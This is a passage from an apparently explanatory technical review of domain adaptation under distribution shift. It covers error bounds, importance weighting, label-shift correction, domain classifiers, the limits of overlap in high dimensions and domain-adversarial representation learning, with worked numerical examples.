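The derivation counts mistakes, so it doesn't apply directly to numerical predictions such as an electric car's range. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended it to other loss functions, which measure how bad a wrong prediction is. Their discrepancy distance is

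disc_L = max_{h, h′ in H} |E_S L(h(x), h′(x)) − E_T L(h(x), h′(x))|

where E_S and E_T are averages over source and target inputs. If L is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, this is half the H-delta-H divergence.

Their main bound holds for any symmetric loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the loss between two predictions is never more than the sum of their losses to a third. The absolute difference in kilometres satisfies it, but the squared difference doesn't, because one error of 2 gives a loss of 4 while two errors of 1 give a total loss of 2. For squared loss, they proved separate guarantees for certain regularised methods, such as kernel ridge regression.

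Their bound also replaces λ. Let h_S be the best classifier in H for the source and h_T the best for the target. The target error of h is then at most

ε_T(h_T) + Pr_S(h ≠ h_S) + disc + Pr_S(h_S ≠ h_T)

The difference matters when even the best classifier makes many mistakes. Suppose H contains a single classifier with an error of 35% in both domains, and the input distributions are identical. The bound with λ gives 35 + 0 + 70 = 105%, which is vacuous. The bound of Mansour and colleagues gives 35%, since both disagreement terms are 0. Neither bound is always better, and the last term of the Mansour bound, like λ, depends on target labels, through h_T.

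Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the source error from the original bound by changing what training aims for. Instead of looking for a classifier with few source errors, his method looks for one that is about as close to every classifier f in H as the source labels are:

Pr_S(h ≠ f) ≤ Pr_S(y ≠ f) + ε for every f in H

This condition, called multiaccuracy, comes from research on algorithmic fairness, and h may have to choose some labels at random to meet it. Applied to h*, it means that h and h* disagree on at most ε_S(h*) + ε of source inputs. That replaces step 3 of the derivation, and the term ε_S(h) disappears:

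ε_T(h) ≤ λ + disc_h + ε

where disc_h is a version of the discrepancy for this particular h. If source and target are identical and the best classifier in H has an error of 20%, then λ is 40%. Ordinary training then has a bound of 60%, and the new method has one of about 40%. But λ remains, as the impossibility theorems require.

### Ways around the worst case

In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and it may reject the task if the two look too different. It must accept if the input distributions are identical. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. Whenever the learner accepts, it supplies a proof that its target error is close to a benchmark.

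That benchmark still includes λ, so rejection protects against a large divergence but not against the lack of a shared rule. With a thousand alternating points per domain, a learner would have little reason to reject, and its guarantee would allow an error of about 99.9%. The tests can also be slow. Stavropoulos proved that, for linear classifiers and normally distributed source inputs, a broad family of algorithms in his version of the framework needs time that grows at least as fast as the number of input features raised to a power proportional to 1/ε.

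Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) argue in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that the worst-case approach gives too much weight to hard but rare cases. They assume covariate shift, and that the source distribution, the target distribution and the labelling rule are drawn jointly from a probability distribution that the learner knows. The best learner then gives each target input the most probable label given the data. If the two labellings of the alternating points are equally probable, even this learner has an expected error of 50%. If the labelling with all zeros is 99 times as probable as the other, its expected error is 1%.

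In one example, adaptation is easy even though the source and target have disjoint supports and the largest possible divergence. Source inputs lie on a vertical line segment centred on the origin. Target inputs lie on a parallel segment of the same length, which may be higher or lower. The true boundary between the labels is always the straight line from the origin through the middle of the target segment, but either side may have the label 1. A single labelled source point shows which side does, and the unlabelled target inputs show where the line runs. The error goes to 0 as the amount of target data grows.

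In another example, the error depends on which domain supplies the labels. Inputs lie on a circle, and every candidate boundary is a line through the centre, tilted by at most 45 degrees from the vertical. Labels from the top and bottom of the circle determine the boundary, so adapting from there to the left and right sides involves no error. Labels from the sides give no information about the tilt, because all the candidates agree there, so even the best learner has an expected error of 25% when adapting from the sides to the top and bottom. The divergence is the same in both directions because it is defined symmetrically.

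These examples show that adaptation can succeed despite a large divergence, but it still requires an assumption. In the line-segment example, adaptation succeeds only because the boundary is known in advance to run through the middle of the target data. If developers were wrong about such an assumption, they again couldn't discover the mistake from source labels and unlabelled target inputs.

*When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) notes that, without target labels, there is no straightforward way to detect that an adaptation method has failed. If the target labels of the alternating points must be all 0 or all 1, one label determines the rest. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 185 randomly chosen labelled target inputs are enough to estimate any fixed classifier's target error to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the divergence or λ.

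Ben-David and colleagues analyse learners that train on both source and target labels, minimising α times the target error plus 1 − α times the source error, where α is a weight between 0 and 1. In their bound, the divergence and λ are multiplied by 1 − α, so both matter less as the weight on target data grows. With enough target labels, the bound is lowest if developers ignore the source data completely, even if they have unlimited source data. Ben-David and colleagues calculate that this happens beyond about 3,130 labelled target examples for a class with VC dimension 1,601 and a combined divergence and λ of 0.715, values close to those in their review experiments.

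## What does overlapping support allow, and how can it be checked?

If the source covers the target and covariate shift holds, we can write a classifier's target error as a weighted average of its errors on source data, without assuming that the joint error λ is small. But some of the weights can be very large, and both conditions are hard to check.

### Reweighting the source

Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the source and target densities of an input x, and let r(x) be the probability that a classifier h is wrong about x. Under covariate shift, r(x) is the same in both domains, because it depends only on h and on P(Y|X=x). Therefore

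ε_T(h) = ∫ p_T(x) r(x) dx = ∫ p_S(x) · [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] · r(x) dx = E_{x∼S}[w(x) r(x)]

where w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) is the importance weight. The second step multiplies and divides by p_S(x), so p_S(x) must be positive wherever p_T(x) is. This is the only place where the argument uses overlap. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the same derivation for any loss function. Developers can estimate the last average from labelled source data, and they can also train a model to minimise it.

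For the pedestrian detector, 90% of the source images come from daytime and 10% from night, while target A, the night-time fleet, has 20% and 80%. If day images have the same distribution in both domains, and night images do too, the weight depends only on the time of day. It is 0.2/0.9 = 2/9 for a day image and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for a night image. Suppose the detector gets 5% of day images and 15% of night images wrong (invented figures). Its source error is 6%, and weighting the source errors gives its error on target A, 0.9 × 2/9 × 5% + 0.1 × 8 × 15% = 13%.

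### What the weighted data are worth

In a source sample of 1,000 images, that 13% rests mostly on 100 night images, each of which counts eight times. The usual measure of the resulting loss of precision is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 900 × (2/9)² + 100 × 8² ≈ 6,444, so the effective sample size is n_eff = 1,000²/6,444 ≈ 155. The 1,000 source images are about as informative as 155 labelled images from the target.

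If only 1% of the source images were taken at night, each night image would have a weight of 80, and the 1,000 images would have an effective sample size of about 16. With no night images, the night weight would be undefined. A programmer who overlooked this and gave every day image a weight of 0.2 would estimate the target error as 1%, because the missing night images would contribute no errors.

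Maia Polo and Vicente adapt a known bound on the gap between a classifier's weighted training error and its target error, and show that the bound is proportional to 1/√(n_eff/n). The bound is about 2.5 times as large for target A as it would be without any shift, and 8 times as large if the source has 1% night images.

They also show that overlap can hold everywhere and still be of little use. In their example, the source has d independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is the same except that every mean is μ. Normal densities are positive everywhere, so the source covers the target. But the effective share of the sample, n_eff/n, approaches exp(−dμ²) as the sample grows. For a shift of half a standard deviation, it is 78% with one feature, 8% with ten and 0.03% with 32, which gives a million examples an effective sample size of about 335. The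 label depends only on the first feature, so the shift in the others doesn't affect the correct label. Even so, decision trees trained with the exact weights on a million examples got worse as the number of features grew. In general, adding a feature cannot raise the effective share.

In practice, developers must also estimate the weights. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the resulting error by a quantity that shrinks roughly as m^(−β/(2β+p)). Here m is the number of examples used to estimate the weights, p is the number of input dimensions, and β measures how smoothly the log of the weight varies. With β = 2 and p = 100, the exponent is −1/52, so halving the bound would take 2⁵² times as much data.

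Knowing the true weights doesn't remove the problem. Maia Polo and Vicente took ten regression datasets, added noise features to most of them to bring the total to 32 features, and split each into training and test data so that the effective share was below 1%. Trees that used a few selected features and estimated weights often did much better than trees that used all the features and the true weights. Maia Polo and Vicente kept only the simulations in which the shift had hurt ordinary training most, so the size of the gain is probably not typical.

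Another response is to limit the weights. *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) weights target inputs as well as source inputs, which allows a lower ceiling on the source weights. Halving the ceiling quadruples the effective sample size but makes the predictions less confident.

Ordinary training is sometimes better than weighting. Suppose a straight line is used to predict an electric car's range from temperature, with source temperatures spread evenly from 0 to 20 degrees and target temperatures spread evenly from 15 to 20. The weight is 4 in the target's range and 0 below it, so weighting discards three quarters of the data. If the true relation is a straight line, the discarded data would have helped to estimate it. If it is a curve, they would have pulled the line away from the best fit between 15 and 20 degrees. Jiao and colleagues credit Shimodaira (2000) with the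 observation that weighting helps when the model class does not contain the true relation, while ordinary training is more efficient when it does. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) also argues for ordinary training when the model class contains the true relation.

### When reweighting makes things worse

Ordinary training and reweighting can give opposite answers, and the data may not show which is right. Ben-David and colleagues demonstrate this with two tasks that share one source. They reuse the source and threshold classifiers from their proof for small λ, where the source labels are all 1 except between 0.97 and 0.99. Here the target inputs are spread evenly between 0.99 and 1, so the source covers them.

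Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.97, which gives the lowest source error. Reweighting ignores every source input below 0.99. The rest all have the label 1, so it chooses the classifier that always answers 1. With large samples, the target errors are:

| | Target labels all 1 | Target labels all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 0% |
| Reweighting | 0% | 100% |

The learner has the same labelled source data and unlabelled target data in both tasks. In the task where the target labels are all 0, covariate shift fails because inputs above 0.99 are labelled 1 in the source and 0 in the target. If developers know that covariate shift holds, they can rule this task out and should reweight the source data.

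But if the source and target points above 0.99 alternate, as they do in the proof, covariate shift holds in both tasks. Exact importance weights then don't exist, but approximate ones do. For example, Mansour and colleagues proposed using linear programming to find weights that bring the source sample as close as possible to the target sample, measured using the available classifiers. These weights lead to the same failure, so reweighting needs overlap as well as covariate shift.

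### How much overlap is enough?

Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, measures overlap by the weight ratio C, the smallest value of p_S(x)/p_T(x) over all inputs that the target can produce. It is the reciprocal of the largest importance weight. If C is positive and covariate shift holds, then for every classifier h

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) / C

because no source error can count more than 1/C times in the weighted average. For target A, C is 1/8, so a detector with a source error of 1% has a target error of at most 8%. The guarantee is loose for weaker detectors. It gives 48% for the detector with a source error of 6%, whose actual target error is 13%, and it is vacuous once the source error reaches 12.5%.

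If developers know a class of limited flexibility that contains a perfect classifier for the source, ordinary training on enough source data makes the source error as small as they like. By this inequality, the target error then becomes small too, without any target data.

Knowing a class that contains a perfect classifier for the target turns out to be much less useful. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, study this case under covariate shift with a weight ratio of at least 1/2, so that no importance weight exceeds 2. For every finite input space X, they construct a class with a VC dimension of only 1 for which no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

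s + t < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|)

Here s and t are the numbers of labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs, |X| is the number of possible inputs, and ε + δ is below 1/2. With ε = δ = 0.1, an input space of a million points requires at least 775 examples. The number of possible EuroCity Persons images is 256 to the power of 5.9 million, so the minimum number of examples has about seven million digits.

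One would expect the square root from the birthday problem. Samples much smaller than √|X| rarely contain the same input twice, so they give no direct evidence about which inputs are more common in the target than in the source.

Ben-David and Urner prove that most of the large sample can be unlabelled target data, with a labelled part of ordinary size. Developers can also avoid the dependence on |X| by assuming that inputs close together usually have the same label. Ben-David reports a guarantee of this kind for a method that gives each target input the label of its nearest source input. However, its error term shrinks as m^(−1/(d+1)), where m is the number of source examples and d is the number of input dimensions, so this guarantee is also weak for images.

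### The same idea for label shift

Under label shift, each label needs a weight, rather than each input. The weight is w(y) = q(y)/p(y), the label's share of the target divided by its share of the source. Overlap then only requires that every label in the target also occurs in the source. This is easy to arrange, but developers can't count q(y) because they have no target labels.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, recover q(y) from the predictions of any reasonable classifier. Under label shift, pedestrians look the same in both domains, so the classifier flags the same share of them. Suppose that on held-out source data it flags 90% of the cut-outs that show a pedestrian and 20% of those that do not. If it flags 48% of the cut-outs from the target, and q is the share that really show a pedestrian, then

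0.48 = 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q)

and q = 0.28/0.7 = 40%. If half of the source cut-outs show a pedestrian, the weights are 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for pedestrians and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the rest, and 1,000 source cut-outs are worth about 960.

For k labels, the same reasoning gives k equations. Lipton and colleagues write them as μ = Cw, where μ lists how often the classifier predicts each label on target data, and the matrix C holds the source probability of each combination of predicted and true label. They solve for w by inverting C, so the classifier can be inaccurate or biased as long as C has an inverse. A classifier that flags pedestrians and empty pavements equally often is useless, because its flag rate would be the same for every q. A weak classifier also magnifies sampling noise. If it flags 55% of pedestrians and 45% of empty pavements, instead of 90% and 20%, an error of one percentage point in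 the measured flag rate becomes an error of ten points in q.

The error of the estimated weights depends on the number of labels and the sample sizes but not on the number of input dimensions, which is a big advantage over input weights for image data. Lipton and colleagues also show that if label shift is the only possible change, the label proportions have changed exactly when the distribution of the classifier's predictions has. Developers can therefore test for label shift just by comparing the classifier's predictions on source and target data.

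All of this depends on the label shift assumption being correct. Suppose that the target is darker and the classifier flags 40% of empty pavements instead of 20%. If 16% of the cut-outs show a pedestrian, the classifier flags 0.9 × 16% + 0.4 × 84% = 48% of them, and the method again returns 40% instead of 16%. Such a mistake can sometimes be detected from the flagging rate. Under label shift, this classifier must flag between 20% and 90% of any target, so a rate of 12% would prove that something else had changed.

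### Training a classifier to tell the domains apart

The standard check on the inputs themselves is a domain classifier. Developers take equal numbers of source and target inputs, label each with the domain it came from, train a classifier on some of them and measure its error on the rest. If the classifier assigns a region B to the target, its error is

err = ½ [Pr_S(B) + 1 − Pr_T(B)]

Rearranging gives 2(Pr_T(B) − Pr_S(B)) = 2(1 − 2·err), which researchers use as an estimate of the divergence. An error of 50% gives 0 and an error of 0% gives the maximum of 2. In the 2006 tagging experiment, the distance of 1.796 corresponds to a domain classifier error of about 5%, and the distance of 0.223 to an error of about 44%. Strictly, estimating the H-delta-H divergence would require the best classifier among those whose regions are disagreements between two members of H, but in practice researchers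 train a convenient classifier and accept an approximation.

The best domain classifier for target A assigns night images to the target. It misclassifies 10% of source images and 20% of target images, so its average error is 15% and the divergence is 1.4.

A domain classifier that outputs probabilities can also be used to calculate the weights. If c(x) is the probability that x came from the target, then the weight is w(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)). For a night image, c is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 8/9, which gives a weight of 8 again. Jiao and colleagues estimate weights this way, as do Maia Polo and Vicente.

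If the classifier accurately separates target inputs from source inputs, the effective sample must be small. When it labels a share a of target inputs and a share b of source inputs as target, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the effective sample size is at most b/a² of the source sample. For target A, this bound is 0.1/0.8² = 15.6%, almost exactly the true value. If a classifier labels 99% of target images and 1% of source images as target, 1,000 source images have an effective sample size of at most about ten.

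But a domain classifier's high accuracy doesn't prove that the source fails to cover the target. If source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and target inputs from 0 to 1, the classifier can be 99.5% accurate even though the source covers the whole target. High accuracy also doesn't prove that a model trained on the source will do badly on the target, since the domains may differ only in something irrelevant, like the yellow pixel in the cats and dogs example.

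Low domain-classifier accuracy is also weak evidence of overlap. If 1% of the target's images show fog and the rest match the source, no domain classifier can be more than 50.5% accurate, even though every fog image lies outside the source's support. The classifier may be too simple to detect a real difference, like the thresholds that could not separate the alternating points. A domain classifier also doesn't use the task labels, so it cannot detect concept shift.

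### Why overlap is rare in high dimensions

Statisticians met the same problem when comparing treated and untreated patients, where they want every patient to have had some chance of being in either group. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, study a strict version of this condition, in which the probability of treatment given a patient's measured characteristics must lie between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above 0. A domain classifier estimates the same probability if we count target examples as treated and source examples as untreated. The paper proves that under strict overlap, no such classifier can have accuracy above 1 − η.

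More features can only help the best possible classifier, so strict overlap becomes harder to satisfy as features accumulate. For groups of equal size, D'Amour and colleagues show that the average difference between the groups' feature means is at most

√(‖Σ‖ / p) · √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4)

where p is the number of features and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. Take η = 0.1 and independent features with a variance of 1. A single feature's mean may differ by up to 2.7 standard deviations, but with 100 features the average difference can be at most 0.27, and with 10,000 at most 0.027. Many tiny differences are therefore enough to destroy strict overlap.

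Overlap can still hold with many features in two cases. First, if the features are strongly correlated, ‖Σ‖ grows with p and the limit need not tighten. Second, if the groups differ only through a few features, overlap in those features guarantees overlap in all of them. Target A is an example of the second case, because the domains differ only in the share of night images, so having 5.9 million pixel values does not harm overlap. Real fleets would also differ in cameras, streets and seasons.

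Adaptation does not always need strict overlap. Two normal distributions with slightly different means violate it for every η, because their density ratio is unbounded in the tails. Yet with one feature and a mean shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the effective share is 99%.

Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that measuring more characteristics makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing, but less plausible that the groups overlap. Similarly, in domain adaptation, including more of what determines the label in the input makes covariate shift more plausible but overlap less plausible.

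Developers can drop the inputs that lack overlap and predict only for the rest, which statisticians call trimming. D'Amour and colleagues prove that, for a chosen η, the share of the pooled data developers can keep is at most the best domain classifier's error divided by η. If that error is 1% and η is 0.1, they must discard at least 90%. The guarantee would then cover only a small part of the images the detector was meant for.

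### Convex hulls are a different test

Another test of whether the training data covers a new input is whether the input falls inside the data's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every training point. For points on a plane, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it. They cite a theorem that, for points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull as d grows, unless the number of training points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points.

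They found the same pattern in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when they represented each image by 512 numbers from a trained network. With 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of about a million training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and to 1% with 30. Since such networks classify images well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolation in this sense is a poor indicator of how well a model will generalise.

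This result about finite samples does not show that the source fails to cover the target. In the theorem, the new points come from the same distribution as the training points, so they lie in that distribution's support by definition. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the point in two dimensions. Each point on a circle, for example, lies outside the hull of any finite set of other points on the circle. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) likewise warns that an input outside the hull need not be out-of-distribution.

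An input can also lie inside the hull but outside the support. If a source contains temperatures from 0 to 5 and from 30 to 35 degrees, its hull includes 20 degrees, where it has no data. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) therefore suggests defining extrapolation as prediction where training data are sparse.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that Balestriero and colleagues had looked in the wrong space. He trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, then reduced the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress data into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the original network's accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images fell inside the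 training hull.

Balestriero and colleagues had already objected to arguments of this kind. They used eight popular methods to compress the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions. Each corner lies outside the hull of the others, but the resulting pictures falsely suggested interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is less arbitrary, because he checked that it kept the information the network uses to classify. But *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification still requires significant extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space, so whether classification looks like interpolation or extrapolation depends heavily on how far one compresses.

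Bonnasse-Gahot also found that a test image's distance to its nearest training image is a more useful measure than hull membership. The smaller this distance, the more likely the network was to label the image correctly, and this relationship was stronger in the better networks.

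## Can a learned representation create the overlap?

Reweighting clear-weather training images cannot help with fog, because there are no foggy images among them to weight more heavily. But a network might map a foggy street and a clear street to nearly the same list of numbers, and a classifier trained on one would then work on the other. Training can produce such a shared representation without target labels, but it can also match the wrong inputs, and unlabelled target data are not enough to detect this.

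### Domain-adversarial training

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known method. The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns an input into a representation, a label predictor turns the representation into a label, and a domain classifier predicts from the representation whether the input came from the source or the target. Labelled source inputs train the label predictor, and inputs from both domains train the domain classifier.

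Let L_label be the average loss of the label predictor on source data and L_domain the average loss of the domain classifier on both domains. The training objective is

E = L_label − κ · L_domain

where κ is a positive number that sets the importance of alignment. The feature extractor and label predictor try to make E small, while the domain classifier tries to make it large by reducing its own loss. With μ as the step size and θ_f, θ_y and θ_d as the weights of the extractor, label predictor and domain classifier, one training step is

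θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_label/∂θ_f − κ · ∂L_domain/∂θ_f)

θ_y ← θ_y − μ · ∂L_label/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μκ · ∂L_domain/∂θ_d

The minus sign in the first line is the only difference from ordinary training. Suppose raising one of the extractor's weights would lower the label loss at a rate of 2 and the domain loss at a rate of 3. The lower label loss is a reason to raise the weight, but the lower domain loss is a reason to reduce it, because the extractor should make the domains harder to tell apart. The net push is 2 − 3κ, so the weight rises if κ is 0.5 and falls if κ is 1.

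Ganin and colleagues implement the minus sign with a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 during backpropagation, so the model can be trained with standard software.

The method is designed to reduce two of the three terms in the target-error bound. The label predictor reduces the source error, and the extractor reduces the estimated divergence. The objective does not include the third term, the joint error λ, although Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that it must be low.

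Learning a shared representation can work even where the source gives the target zero probability. Johansson and colleagues discuss a standard test in which the source is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the target is the same digits laid over colour photographs. In earlier studies, models reached over 55% accuracy on the target when trained on the source alone, over 80% with unlabelled target data added, and over 95% with target labels. Some representation must therefore fit both domains fairly well.

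*MASH-Bench* (2026) tests whether classifiers of mass-shooting risk transfer between data sources. In one target dataset, most feature values are "Unknown". Importance weighting and covariance matching retained no signal there, but domain-adversarial training retained a modest one. The paper's proposed explanation is that the adversarial method needs only some shared part of the representation that still carries information about the label.

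### Perfect alignment with reversed labels

Aligned representations are easy to make. A function that sends every input to the same point aligns any two domains, but training would not select it because its source error would be high. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* gives an example of an aligned representation that training would select.

Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, with the label 0 up to −1/2 and 1 above it. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, with the label 1 below 3/2 and 0 from 3/2 up. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, labels every input in both domains correctly, so λ = 0.

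Now suppose the representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, and no domain classifier can do better than chance. But a point above 1/2 in the new space has the label 1 if it came from the source and 0 if it came from the target, and below 1/2 the labels are reversed. At every point, any classifier is right for one domain and wrong for the other, so its source and target errors add up to 1. Low source error therefore guarantees high target error, and λ has risen from 0 to 1.

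If we keep the source map but send each target input x to 2 − x, the domains again match perfectly, and this time the labels agree.

| Input | Domain | Label | Representation with target shifted | Representation with target reflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | Source | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | Source | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | Target | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.75 | Target | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

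Both representations allow zero source error and leave the domain classifier at chance, so the objective has the same value for both. A network might learn the reflection because it is the smoother function. But if the target labels were swapped, the reflection would be wrong, and the learner would still have the same data.

Johansson and colleagues give a two-dimensional example of the same problem. Inputs lie in a square centred on the origin, and the label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. The source occupies the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the target occupies the other two. The representation may keep only one of the two coordinates. Each coordinate has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the source labels perfectly, because all source inputs on the left are also in the upper half. However, a classifier that uses height labels every target input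 correctly, while one that uses horizontal position labels them all incorrectly. A learner that knows a perfect common representation exists still can't tell which coordinate to keep.

Johansson and colleagues also prove more generally that fixing the representation cannot raise the divergence or lower λ, because the classifiers built on it form a subset of those the network could express. Adversarial training searches for representations with a small divergence but cannot detect changes in λ.

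### When label proportions differ

When label proportions differ between domains, exact alignment fails whichever representation is chosen. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a source that is half dogs and half cats and a target that is 25% dogs and 75% cats. If the representations have identical distributions, any classifier must predict the same share of dogs in both domains. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore predicts 50% dogs in the target, where only 25% are dogs, so it misclassifies at least 25% of the target animals. In general, under exact alignment, a classifier with no source errors has a target error of at least the difference in label proportions.

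*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* proves a version that also covers source errors and imperfect alignment. It measures distance with the Jensen–Shannon distance, d_JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with disjoint supports. Let Y_S and Y_T be the label distributions in the two domains and Z_S and Z_T the distributions of representations. If the labels are at least as far apart as the representations, then

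ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ · (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))²

For the cats and dogs, the label distance is about 0.22. With perfect alignment, the two errors must add up to at least 2.4%, which is much weaker than the 25% from the simple counting argument. However, the theorem shows how much alignment is too much, because the lower limit disappears once the representations are as far apart as the labels. The theorem gives only a necessary condition for low error in both domains. In the reversed-label example, both domains have equal shares of each label, so the lower limit is 0 even though the errors add up to 100%.

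The paper reports four adaptation experiments with three collections of digit images that have different label proportions. In each, the target accuracy of domain-adversarial training rose within ten iterations, then slowly declined while the source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theorem, although other differences between the collections could also contribute to the decline.

### Overlap is enough, but creating it has a cost

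Johansson and colleagues argue that alignment is a stronger condition than adaptation requires. For example, the source covers the night-time fleet (target A), so a representation that keeps day and night apart allows reweighting, even though the densities differ a lot. Adversarial training would push the representation to discard the time of day, which is unnecessary and could remove useful information.

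Their bound replaces the distance between densities with a measure of missing support. For a classifier f on a representation z, and counting mistakes, it says

ε_T ≤ (weighted source error) + (support gap) + η

The weights are p_T(z)/p_S(z) wherever the source density is at least a chosen ε, and 1 elsewhere. The support gap is how much more probability the target has than the source in regions where the source density is below ε. Developers can estimate both terms without target labels. If the source covers the target well in the representation space, the gap is 0 even if the densities differ greatly.

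The remaining term, η, is the difference between the classifier's actual target error and the error it would have if the target's representations were labelled as they are in the source. In the reversed-label example, the weighted source error and the support gap are both 0, and η is 1. Covariate shift holds for the inputs in this example but fails for the representations, because the representation 0.75 comes from the input −0.25 in one domain and 1.75 in the other.

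If the representation is invertible, meaning that the input can be recovered from it, then η is 0 under covariate shift. But an invertible representation cannot create overlap, because inputs that never occur in the source get representations that never occur in the source. To create overlap, a network has to give some target inputs the same representations as source inputs, which is harmless only if the inputs that share a representation have the same labels. Unlabelled target data cannot show whether they do. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that η tends to be smaller for representations that are closer to invertible. This would justify methods that also train a network to reconstruct the input from its representation.

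One test of the argument used MNIST as the source and removed more and more digits from the target. The source always covers the target, so training on the source alone should do well. Domain-adversarial training got steadily worse as digits were removed. When the target was the digits laid over photographs, domain-adversarial training helped if few digits were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

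In a further test, retraining only the final predictor on target labels, with the learned representation kept fixed, gave accuracy close to that of a model trained entirely on labelled target data. The representation therefore still contained the information needed to classify the target. The failure came from the representation placing target digits where it placed different digits from the source.

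### Relaxed alignment and matching within classes

One response is to align less. Wu and colleagues require only that

p_T(z) / p_S(z) ≤ 1 + β

for every representation z, with β chosen in advance. This caps the importance weights in the representation space, so the source has to cover the target but need not match it. For the cats and dogs, cats make up 75% of the target and 50% of the source, so a ratio of 1.5 is enough and β can be 0.5. One implementation compares the target only with the fraction 1/(1 + β) of source examples that look most like the target to the domain classifier.

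In a synthetic test, the source had equal shares of two classes and the target had 10% and 90%. Training on the source alone reached 89% target accuracy, while domain-adversarial training reached 59%. All five relaxed methods reached more than 99% with β = 4. With β = 0.5, below the 0.8 that this shift requires, three of the five did worse than training on the source alone. Developers who don't know the target's label proportions can't tell how large β must be, although a larger value seems safer here. On real digits, when the target contained only the digits 5 to 9, source-only training reached 60% and adversarial training 28%. The relaxed versions reached between 49% and 68%, so some did worse than source-only training.

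Relaxed alignment still permits reversed labels. Wu and colleagues rule them out by assuming that the target consists of connected clusters, each with a single label and each partly overlapping the source. If the representation is continuous and keeps the source classes a fixed distance apart, it cannot split a cluster, so the whole cluster gets the label of the part that the source covers. In their example, the source contains small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target contains medium-sized and large ones. For the pedestrian detector, the argument would apply if the source included light haze and the target ranged from light haze to dense fog. The company's actual source contains only clear weather, so the assumption fails.

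Developers can sometimes fill such a gap with intermediate domains. In gradual adaptation, a model labels data from the nearest domain, trains on those labels, and repeats this with each successive domain until it reaches the target. In *Transfer learning via interpolating structures*, Dardeno, Hughes and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to monitoring structures for damage. They connect a simplified bridge to a simplified aeroplane through a chain of computer models with gradually changing geometry, and report that transfer through intermediate structures can be more accurate than direct transfer. Wrong labels can accumulate along the chain, especially if its steps are large or the route is long and indirect.

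Another response to label shift is to match the domains class by class, aligning dogs with dogs and cats with cats. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) distinguishes three things that methods hold constant across domains: the distribution of representations, that distribution within each class, and the probability of each label given the representation. Except in degenerate cases, they cannot all stay constant when label proportions change. Suppose a representation records only whether an animal has a long snout, as 80% of dogs and 20% of cats do in both domains. In the source, where 50% of animals are dogs, 50% of animals have long snouts and 80% of those are dogs. In the target, where 25% are dogs, 35% have long snouts and 57% of those are dogs. The distribution within each class is the same in both domains, but the other two quantities change, as they should.

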